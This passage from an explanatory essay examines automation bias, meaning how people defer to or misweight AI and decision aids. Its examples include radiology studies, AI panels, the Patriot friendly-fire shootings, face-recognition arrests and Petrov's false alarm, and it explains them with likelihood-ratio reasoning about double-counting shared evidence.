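*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it.

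Later experiments paid participants ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. When researchers reminded them of the money before every question, participants consulted the AI on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the roughly 28% that people got right without the AI. But most of these participants did not know the answer, so trusting the AI over a guess was not foolish unless they suspected that the questions were chosen to defeat it. Liel and Zalmanson's workers did not have this reason to follow the AI.

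Beck and colleagues offered a bonus only to the most accurate tenth of their participants and found no consistent benefit. The kind of stake evidently matters, and a remote chance of a small payment is a much weaker test than believing that a mistake will hurt somebody.

In a real workplace, higher stakes can increase deference. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. Doctors in the United States who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, may be flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licences. Such people defer because they fear how other people will react, not because they overrate the machine. This agrees with Zhong's finding that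 normative influence is stronger in teams of humans than in teams of AIs.

### Panels of AIs

In the classic experiment on normative pressure, Solomon Asch in the 1950s asked people to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but participants went along with the group on 37% of trials on average. Liel and Zalmanson modelled their setup on this kind of research. Their participants followed a single AI on a screen less often than Asch's followed the group, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

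Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether a group of AIs influences people more than one does. They recruited 348 people in Japan to make predictions from short American profiles. Depending on the group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants made a first prediction, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. Every AI was right on exactly 70% of cases, but the AIs made mistakes on different cases. Participants' first predictions were right 64% of the time.

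In two of the tasks, using three AIs instead of one improved accuracy, from about 71% to 74% for income and from about 64% to 68% for dating. Using five AIs did not improve it further. The number of AIs had little consistent effect on how much people relied on them, but agreement among the AIs had a large effect. The table shows the share of disagreements in which participants switched from their first answer to that of the AI, or of the majority of AIs.

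| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, one dissenter | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, one dissenter | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, two dissenters | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When the AIs all agreed, people were more likely to accept correct advice and much less likely to reject wrong advice. In the income task, participants who were right at first kept their answer against a mistaken majority 60% of the time when one of three AIs dissented, but only 21% when all three agreed. With five AIs, a single dissenter significantly reduced how often people switched their answers in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task.

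A sensible person would also pay more attention to a unanimous panel. If the AIs' errors were independent and equally common for both answers, each vote would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and opposing votes would cancel. A four-to-one majority would then count as much as three unanimous votes. But in all three tasks, participants switched less often when a panel of five split four to one than when a panel of three was unanimous. A single AI, a two-to-one majority and a three-to-two majority should also count the same, but switching fell with each added dissenter.

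Dissent thus seems to have weakened the AIs' influence by more than a count of votes would justify. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test this comparison, which is between different groups of about 30 people. The AIs had all learned from the same data, so their errors were probably not independent. Participants could also reasonably have taken disagreement as a sign that the case was difficult.

There is less evidence that the panels exerted the kind of social pressure Asch studied. In every condition, participants rated the pressure they felt below 2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba ran 18 comparisons to test whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI more intelligent, also switched more often. Three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not change how much people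 relied on them. Some participants wrote that they felt pushed, but one explained that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." This is informational conformity, which fits most of the results. It also means that a company could cheaply create the appearance of expert agreement by running several AIs that share the same faults.

### Failing to look and overriding what one sees

Effort, authority and discomfort can lead to weak automation bias, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence, or to the strong form, in which they knowingly override it. The weak form resembles negligence, while the strong form involves handing over a judgement that the person had a duty to make. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* illustrates the weak form with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 medical students used prescribing software. On simple cases, wrong advice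 increased their commission errors by 65.8%, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

Either label applies only if the person can get to the evidence in practice. Someone whose employer allows a few seconds per case cannot realistically check, so Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx do not count the resulting errors as automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a user's trust in an aid should match its real ability, however confident the user feels. They are responding to the doubt that the strong form exists, since people who drop their own view for the aid's may simply have had little confidence in their own, which would make deferring rational. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but is unsure. He knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few such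 applicants, but he accepts its high-risk rating because it has generally served him well. His low confidence does not excuse him, since he had a specific reason to distrust the software in this case.

The answer works for the loan officer, but it is harder to apply to the real experts whom Jovchevski and colleagues also cite. In Rosbach's experiment, the pathologists adopted the AI's answer over their own earlier judgement in 67 of 560 estimates. This made 38 estimates worse and 29 better, a split that could easily be due to chance. The pathologists had made their earlier judgements two weeks before, so they may not have remembered them, and some would probably have answered differently the second time even without the AI.

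Klingbeil's players are a better example, because many of them acted against a view they had formed minutes earlier. Liel and Zalmanson's workers may be another, although a worker who can classify an image perfectly may still click on the AI's answer without looking at the image. Displaying the contrary evidence more prominently can help people who have not looked at it, but it will do little for those who have already seen it and trust the machine more.

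## How does a faint signal become a confident decision?

After an alert from the breast cancer aid, the chance of cancer is only 7.5%, and few surgeons would knowingly operate on that. But usually the radiologist then checks the scan again, a colleague glances at it, and the referring doctor reads both opinions. The diagnosis feels more certain with each agreement. Sometimes it is, but the reviewers may all be repeating the same piece of evidence.

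### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the radiologist is as accurate as the aid. She recognises 80% of cancers, wrongly suspects 10% of healthy patients, and makes her mistakes independently of the aid. Her agreement with an alert then has a likelihood ratio of 8, just as the alert did. The odds of cancer rise from 8:99 to 64:99, or about 39%. If a third reader of the same accuracy, whose mistakes are also independent, agrees too, the odds become 512:99, or about 84%.

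The table shows the same calculation for 100,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have cancer.

| Who suspects cancer | Patients with cancer | Healthy patients | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |
| The aid and one independent reader | 640 | 990 | 39% |
| The aid and two independent readers | 512 | 99 | 84% |
| The aid and two readers who share all its errors | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |

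When three readers judge independently, all three wrongly flag only one healthy patient in a thousand, so their agreement is strong evidence. In the last row, whatever misleads the aid also misleads the readers, so their agreement removes none of the false alerts and the correct figure is still 7.5%. Someone who assumes the readers are independent will believe it is 84%.

For any two pieces of evidence A and B, the general formula is

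joint likelihood ratio = LR(A) × LR(B given A)

where LR(B given A) is the probability of B when A has occurred and the event is real, divided by the probability of B when A has occurred and the event is not real. If the two are independent, the second term is simply B's ordinary likelihood ratio. If B always accompanies A, both probabilities are 1 and the second term is 1, so B adds nothing. A third piece of evidence needs a term that takes both earlier ones into account, LR(C given A and B), and so on.

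Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the radiologist confirms 90% of the aid's correct alerts but also 50% of its false ones, because she and the software misread some of the same folds of tissue. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and raises the chance of cancer to about 13%. She could still be right about 80% of cancers and 90% of healthy patients, so her overall accuracy would not reveal these shared errors. Detecting them requires measuring how often she agrees with the aid when it is wrong.

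Two people's errors can overlap because they examine the same data in similar ways, or because one hears the other's opinion before forming their own. The panels of AIs all trained on the same data had the first problem. A radiologist who looks at the software's marks before the scan may have both problems.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people ignore this overlap between their own information and the AI's, a mistake known as *correlation neglect*. Extra evidence never hurts a perfect reasoner, who can always disregard it, but it can hurt a person who counts shared evidence twice. In the model, even a weak AI helps when the overlap is small. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When the overlap is high, it is always better to leave the decision to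 either the person or the AI alone.

The model also shows why a second opinion can help. For a very rare disease, neither a doctor nor an AI may be able to reach the confidence that treatment requires, but together they might if they draw on different evidence. Combining weak signals is therefore often right, but it is a mistake to treat them as more independent than they are.

### How experts combine an AI's opinion with their own

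*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals make this mistake. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, gave the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. For some patients they saw only the X-ray. For others they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Few of these conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

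The AI, which used only the X-ray, matched the specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was nearly certain that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI had not seen, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

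Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who underweights a good prediction moves in the right direction but stops short, so she still ends up better off than without it. To find out what else was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues looked at the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI, and fitted their final estimates to a formula:

log of final odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log of the odds from the radiologist's own reading

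A perfect reasoner would have b and d equal to 1 and would use a likelihood ratio that allowed for the overlap between the AI's reading and the reasoner's own. The formula fitted the radiologists best when the likelihood ratio ignored this overlap, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. They behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent evidence, but gave it about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence should get.

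An invented case shows how these two mistakes interact. One patient in ten has a certain abnormality. From the same shadow on a scan, a radiologist estimates a 40% probability of the abnormality and the AI estimates 30%. If neither has any other information, the right answer probably lies between 30% and 40%. But 30% is well above the base rate of 10%, so the AI's prediction looks like evidence for the abnormality, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of her own and gives it full weight will raise her estimate to 72%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she will raise it to about 50%, even though the AI's estimate was lower than hers.

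The real radiologists showed this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their estimates rose on average, although correct use of the prediction would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that someone who ignored the overlap would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. The radiologists' accuracy fell in those cases.

This is an inference from the numbers, since nobody asked the radiologists whether they thought the AI's errors were independent of theirs. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or just misunderstood how the AI worked. They did rule out one alternative, that doctors fear liability and report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there. The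 result is also an average, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

Giving the AI too little weight is the opposite of automation bias as the researchers define it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same underweighting in an experiment where the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a probability. Underweighting partly protects against double-counting. If a reader with the radiologists' estimated weights put the chance of breast cancer at 7.5% from her own reading, an alert from the example aid would raise her estimate to about 16% instead of 39%. Persuading her to trust the aid more, without teaching her that it relies on the same evidence she does, would make the double-counting worse.

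### When the alert comes first

An alert can also change what a person sees when they look for themselves. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. Ten scans had at least one false alert, usually where the software had mistaken a loop in a blood vessel for an aneurysm. The researchers first showed the radiologists five correct alerts to build their trust, and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images.

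The three least experienced readers had at most a year of experience in neuroradiology. They rated the falsely marked spots "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software, up from 9 without it. Among the three moderately experienced readers, the number of "certainly not" ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance. Among the three most experienced, it stayed at 19.

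Some of this shift is reasonable. Kim and colleagues cite typical figures for such software of 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, which give an alert a likelihood ratio of about 5.5. A reader who put the chance of an aneurysm at 1% before the alert should raise it to about 5%, and "likely not" might then be a more honest rating than "certainly not". A skilled reader has less reason to change their rating. The experiment does not separate sensible adjustment from bias in each reading, and three readers per group is a very small sample.

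The alerts also helped the inexperienced readers, whose detection of real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%. But half the scans in the experiment had correct alerts and no false ones, a far higher share than in normal practice. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 2% of people have an aneurysm and that one alert in nine would be real, though their starting figures give closer to one in ten. Scanning 1,000 people would produce about 160 false alerts. If inexperienced readers responded to those as they did in the experiment, they would recommend follow-up MRI scans for about 65 more healthy people than without the software.

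A faint signal can also lead to action without convincing anyone. Two of the readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an alert for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an alert, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. The radiologist's estimate may still be accurate, but the alert has lowered the threshold for ordering a scan. A colleague who later sees the order may assume the radiologist was worried and count it as further evidence of an aneurysm.

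### A simulated nuclear crisis

An undergraduate thesis tested how much an AI's opinion can influence people when the possible consequences are extreme. In a survey, 113 people read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators, such as whether military communications had suddenly gone quiet. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked.

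Some participants also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched one, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

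The AI based its assessment only on indicators that participants knew, so it added no new facts about North Korea. The assessment could still have been useful if the AI was better at interpreting 25 indicators than a person in a hurry. But participants had seen the AI succeed only four times, which is weak grounds for starting a nuclear war. Those with the reliable AI also raised their own estimates of the risk, so many of them seem to have believed the warning, not just obeyed it.

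The result comes from a student's thesis and needs to be replicated. The percentages are consistent with groups of 35, 34 and 44 people. If those were the sizes, the main finding rests on 11 people who launched a strike with the reliable AI, compared with 3 who did so with no AI. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise. No group received the same warning from a human adviser, so the experiment does not show whether people were deferring to a machine or would have followed any adviser with a good record. The last warning was false for everyone, so it also does not show whether people who had seen the AI fail had become better judges of it or would have dismissed a correct warning too.

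### Friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. It can fire automatically, but in both cases people decided to fire.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were flying back to their ship over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the military investigators' findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected the jet and mistook it for a missile coming towards the battery. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting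 the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Three parties agreed, which in the breast cancer example would have justified raising the probability from 7.5% to 84%. But the command centre had already heard from the first battery, so its agreement probably added little. The second battery detected the jet itself, but with the same type of system, and whatever made a jet look like a missile on one Patriot radar could well have had the same effect on another. The investigators' public summary did not explain how the operators mistook the jet for a missile, so it is unclear how much the errors overlapped.

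More is known about the other shooting, which happened eleven days earlier. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributory factors, which fall under machine error, rules, time pressure and deference.

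The machine error began when Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The software used very broad criteria, based on such missiles all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The Tornado should also have answered an automatic radio query to identify itself as friendly, but its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted type of query, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

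The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they complied with those rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command reached the same conclusion. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited longer, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

Deference to the system is harder to isolate. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. But this crew also had little evidence to weigh against the symbol on the screen, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors by people who cannot realistically check an aid do not count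 as automation bias. By that standard, this error is at best a doubtful example. Kahn and colleagues do count the Patriot shootings as automation bias, but they attribute it to the organisation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and they criticise training that drilled routines at the expense of judgement.

An operator could also have counted the missing radio reply twice. The software already treated it as one sign of a missile, so it was not separate confirmation of the missile symbol. The ministry's account doesn't make clear whether anyone made this mistake. The silence was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense.

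The board also compared the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew during the 30 days of fighting with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. If that ratio were the base rate, the evidence for a missile would need a combined likelihood ratio of over 4,000 to make a missile as likely as a friendly aircraft. The comparison is rough, because most flights never looked like a missile on radar and the Tornado resembled a different type of missile. But the board noted that with millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, even a very rare failure could lead to a shooting.

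The operators also had some reason to trust Patriot. It stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth, and no missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A crew that hesitated over a real missile might have died. Patriot's designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, where a largely automatic system makes sense, but the Army used it in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

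But more human control does not guarantee a better decision. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with AEGIS, a similar system that the US Navy uses with far more emphasis on human judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of an attack, confidently reported a descending military aircraft.

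### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police who arrest someone after a face-recognition match usually have far more time than a missile crew. Nine months passed between the incident in Jacksonville Beach and the warrant for Robert Dillon's arrest, so a lack of time to think cannot explain the arrest. The Patriot crew's rules also allowed them to fire at the Tornado, whereas police policy treated a match only as a lead.

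The software was built to find people who resembled the suspect, and it found one. Among more than 38 million images, it would probably have found a close resemblance even if none of them showed the real culprit. The error was to conclude that the two were the same person. Much of the apparent confirmation came from the restaurant manager who picked Dillon out of six photographs.

Some invented figures show how little evidence such a choice may provide. Suppose the manager would pick the real culprit 80% of the time. If police had suspected an innocent man for an unrelated reason, perhaps because he had parked nearby, she might pick him by chance one time in six. Her choice would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.167, or about 4.8. But if the software had selected an innocent man because he looked like the culprit, and the other five faces resembled the culprit less closely, she might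 pick him 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3. An honest and careful witness would make the same choice in both cases, but it is weaker evidence when the suspect was put in the line-up because he looked like the culprit.

The contrary evidence was more independent of the software, because the distance to Dillon's home, his scar and the licence plate search did not depend on how much his face resembled the suspect's. None of these facts proved his innocence, since he could have travelled in somebody else's car, but each should have lowered the odds that he was the suspect.

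If the officer deliberately kept some of these facts from the judge, as the complaint alleges, deference alone does not explain the arrest. Whatever the officer's reason for leaving them out, the judge could not correct a mistake that the warrant application did not reveal. As with the command centre in Iraq, a second decision-maker offered little protection when their information came through the first.

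The complaint's count of fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person or how many wrongful arrests never became public.

Kahn and colleagues describe a larger failure of the same kind that did not involve AI. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run its local branches, because faulty accounting software showed money missing. Either hundreds of sub-postmasters had become thieves or one piece of software was wrong. Because every shortfall came from the same software, a growing number of improbable thefts should have cast more doubt on it, even though each new shortfall could look like evidence of another theft.

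### An officer who doubted the alarm

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack because he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new and relatively untested (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). The system had mistaken sunlight and clouds for missiles.

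We can express Petrov's first reason as a likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred real first strikes would involve so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. A count of five then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, so the odds of an attack are 50 times lower than if the alarm had given no number. The system counted each apparent missile as a threat, but it did not take into account what Petrov knew about how countries fight nuclear wars. His knowledge was independent evidence, even though it did not come from another instrument.

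His second reason was that the alert came from a new system. A new system's false-alarm rate is uncertain, so its alert should carry less weight than the same alert from a system with a long, good record. The participants in the nuclear experiment who had seen their AI fail had a similar reason for doubt, while the Patriot crews had learned to trust a system with a record of success.

Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol. He had good reasons before he knew the outcome, so his decision was more than a lucky guess. But we can't tell from one famous success how often such reasoning works. People remember him because the alarm was false. If the United States had launched a real attack with five missiles, the same reasoning would have led him to keep silent.

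## How does a real anomaly get ignored?

People who overlook a real anomaly usually have no alarm to consider, unlike Petrov, who had to decide whether to believe one. Rare events are easy to miss even without a decision aid. An aid can make this worse, because people look mainly at what it marks and assume the rest is normal.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but up to 30% when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017).

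When targets are rare, people seem to need a closer match before they report an ambiguous shape as a target, and to give up sooner on each image. Eye-tracking has shown that most misses happen because people stop searching before their eyes land on the target. Haste is only part of the explanation, since the effect persisted when researchers made participants wait before answering.

When targets are rare, it is reasonable up to a point to demand stronger evidence and to stop searching sooner. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal criterion for reporting a target is 99 times stricter when one image in a hundred contains a target than when half of them do. A long search is also less likely to find anything. But missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan, so the criterion that suits everyday life is too strict for screening.

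Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible.

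The laboratory readers also knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. A cleaner comparison was impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer. Other researchers have found little or no effect of prevalence in medical images. In a 2003 study, for example, prevalence barely changed how well readers separated normal from abnormal chest images. But even when that ability stays the same, readers can still report fewer cancers at low prevalence by using a stricter criterion.

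AI could in principle raise the prevalence by removing the safest cases from a radiologist's list. But according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe calculated that removing half the cases in breast screening would only raise the prevalence among the rest from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

### Marks that steer the eyes

An aid that marks most of the targets often helps people, but it can also make them more likely to miss the targets it leaves unmarked. In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers as they searched noisy images for a target. Some of the observers had a simulated computer-aided detection (CAD) system that marked 75% of the targets. In the first of two experiments, the marks improved performance overall, but observers with the aid missed unmarked targets more often than observers without it missed similar targets. They also looked at less of each image.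 In the second experiment, the marks were meant to help observers identify objects rather than locate them, and they did not clearly help or hurt performance.

Kunar and colleagues ran the test on real mammograms, pasting a picture of a tumour into some of them, with volunteers who were not radiologists. In an experiment without an aid, 24 people missed 0.7% of the tumours when half the images contained one, and 10.2% when only 2% of the images did. Another 24 people then searched 5,000 images, again with tumours in 2%, while a red box simulated CAD. The box surrounded the tumour in 60% of the images that had one, appeared in the wrong place in 20%, and was missing in the other 20%.

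| Position of the box | Share of tumours | Tumours missed |
|---|---|---|
| Around the tumour | 60% | 5.6% |
| Somewhere else | 20% | 14.8% |
| No box | 20% | 25.8% |
| All tumours with the aid | 100% | 11.5% |
| All tumours without the aid | 100% | 10.2% |

The 11.5% is the average of the three rows above it, weighted by their shares. The aid therefore did not reduce misses overall, and mostly shifted them to the tumours it failed to mark. However, people with the aid searched five times as many rare-tumour images, so tiredness may have contributed to their misses.

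The low-prevalence effect helps explain why participants did worst on tumours with no box. Of the 1,250 images with a box, 80 (6.4%) contained a tumour, compared with only 20 (0.5%) of the 3,750 images without one. With any useful aid, anomalies are rarer among the unflagged cases than in the full set, and the more anomalies the aid catches, the rarer they become among the rest.

The pattern changed in a harder version of the task, in which participants looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. When cancer prevalence was 2%, participants missed 3.0% of cancers inside the box, 24.4% of those outside it and 16.3% of those in images with no box. A separate group without the aid missed 20.0%. Participants therefore missed more cancers when the box was misplaced than when there was no box, but the aid roughly halved misses overall.

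Some of that improvement came from participants reporting more masses overall, including in healthy images. Participants with the aid reported a mass in 32% of healthy images without a box and 47% of those with one, compared with 13% for the group without the aid. When they found a cancer outside the box, they called it cancerous only 60% of the time, compared with 74% when there was no box. A misplaced box can therefore lead people to misjudge an anomaly even after they have seen it.

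### Cancers that the software missed

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what professionals do when detection software misses a cancer. Twenty British film readers who had used the same software in an earlier trial read 60 cases with its marks. Thirty of the women had cancer. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software correctly marked only ten of the cancers. In eleven others it marked only healthy areas, and in nine it marked nothing. The readers did so badly that the researchers asked 19 others to read the same cases without the software.

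| What the software marked | Cancers recalled with the software | Cancers recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Only healthy areas | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without them, the figures for cases with no marks become 33% and 54%, which is still a large gap.

Because the second group was not part of the original plan, the researchers could not assign readers at random. The readers without software recalled more women in every category, including about 12% of the healthy women, compared with about 7% in the other group. They may have been more willing to recall women in general. But the gap between the groups was much wider for cancers with no marks than for cancers the software had marked correctly, which a general difference in willingness does not easily explain.

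The readers also had reason to find a lack of marks reassuring. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had included only one or two cancers with no marks, along with 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and the researchers had disguised the change. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful because fewer were distracting.

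Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the software's missing marks could have led readers to miss cancers. Some readers may have stopped searching too early. Others may have noticed a suspicious area and then decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. These readers would have been using the software to diagnose, although its designers built it only to point out areas worth a look.

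A later analysis of readers' notes from the earlier trial makes the second explanation more plausible. As AuntMinnieEurope reported in 2008, Alberdi's team found that a mark made readers more likely both to notice an area and to consider it suspicious. If readers treat a mark as evidence of cancer, they will probably treat the absence of a mark as evidence against cancer.

Eye-tracking can help tell these explanations apart. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software. The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases, and the readers' median sensitivity on those cases fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their gaze also settled on fewer points per second, 0.44 instead of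 0.47.

Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort" in a passage from their full paper quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). The readers' fixation rate fell by only 6%, which seems too little to explain why detection fell by almost half. That rate is an average over the whole image, though, so it could hide one neglected area. Some readers may also have looked at the cancer and dismissed it, or looked without noticing it. In a well-known experiment cited in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026), 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, although many had looked straight at it.

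In Taib's experiment, even the AI's marks could reassure readers. The AI scored each suspicious area from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored at least 10. On healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which the AI's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. The readers may have concluded from the low scores that the image was probably normal.

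The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in normal practice, so 39% is not an estimate of how many such cancers radiologists find at work. Every reader also did the session without AI first, so the order could have affected the results. But the readers had little experience of working with AI, so prolonged habituation to a reliable system cannot be the whole explanation.

Looking less at unmarked areas is not always harmful. Jessie Gommers and colleagues also tracked radiologists' eyes, and AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. AI improved the accuracy of cancer detection, according to RSNA (2025), the radiological society that published the study. Radiologists have limited time, and spending more of it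 on suspicious areas is a good choice as long as the AI has flagged the right ones.

### Why the total hides the loss

As with Skitka's students, an aid can help people find more anomalies overall while making them worse at finding the ones it misses. Suppose an operator working alone would find 70% of 100 anomalies, and an aid flags 80 of them. Assume the operator acts on every correct flag and the unflagged anomalies are no harder to find than the others.

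| | Found among the 80 flagged | Found among the 20 unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| With the aid, search unchanged | 80 | 14 | 94 |
| With the aid, less careful search | 80 | 6 | 86 |

In the last row, the operator's catch rate on unflagged cases has fallen from 70% to 30%. She now misses eight anomalies that she would have found alone. But a manager who compares the results before and after the aid arrived will see an improvement from 70 to 86. In general,

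total detection = s + (1 − s) × u

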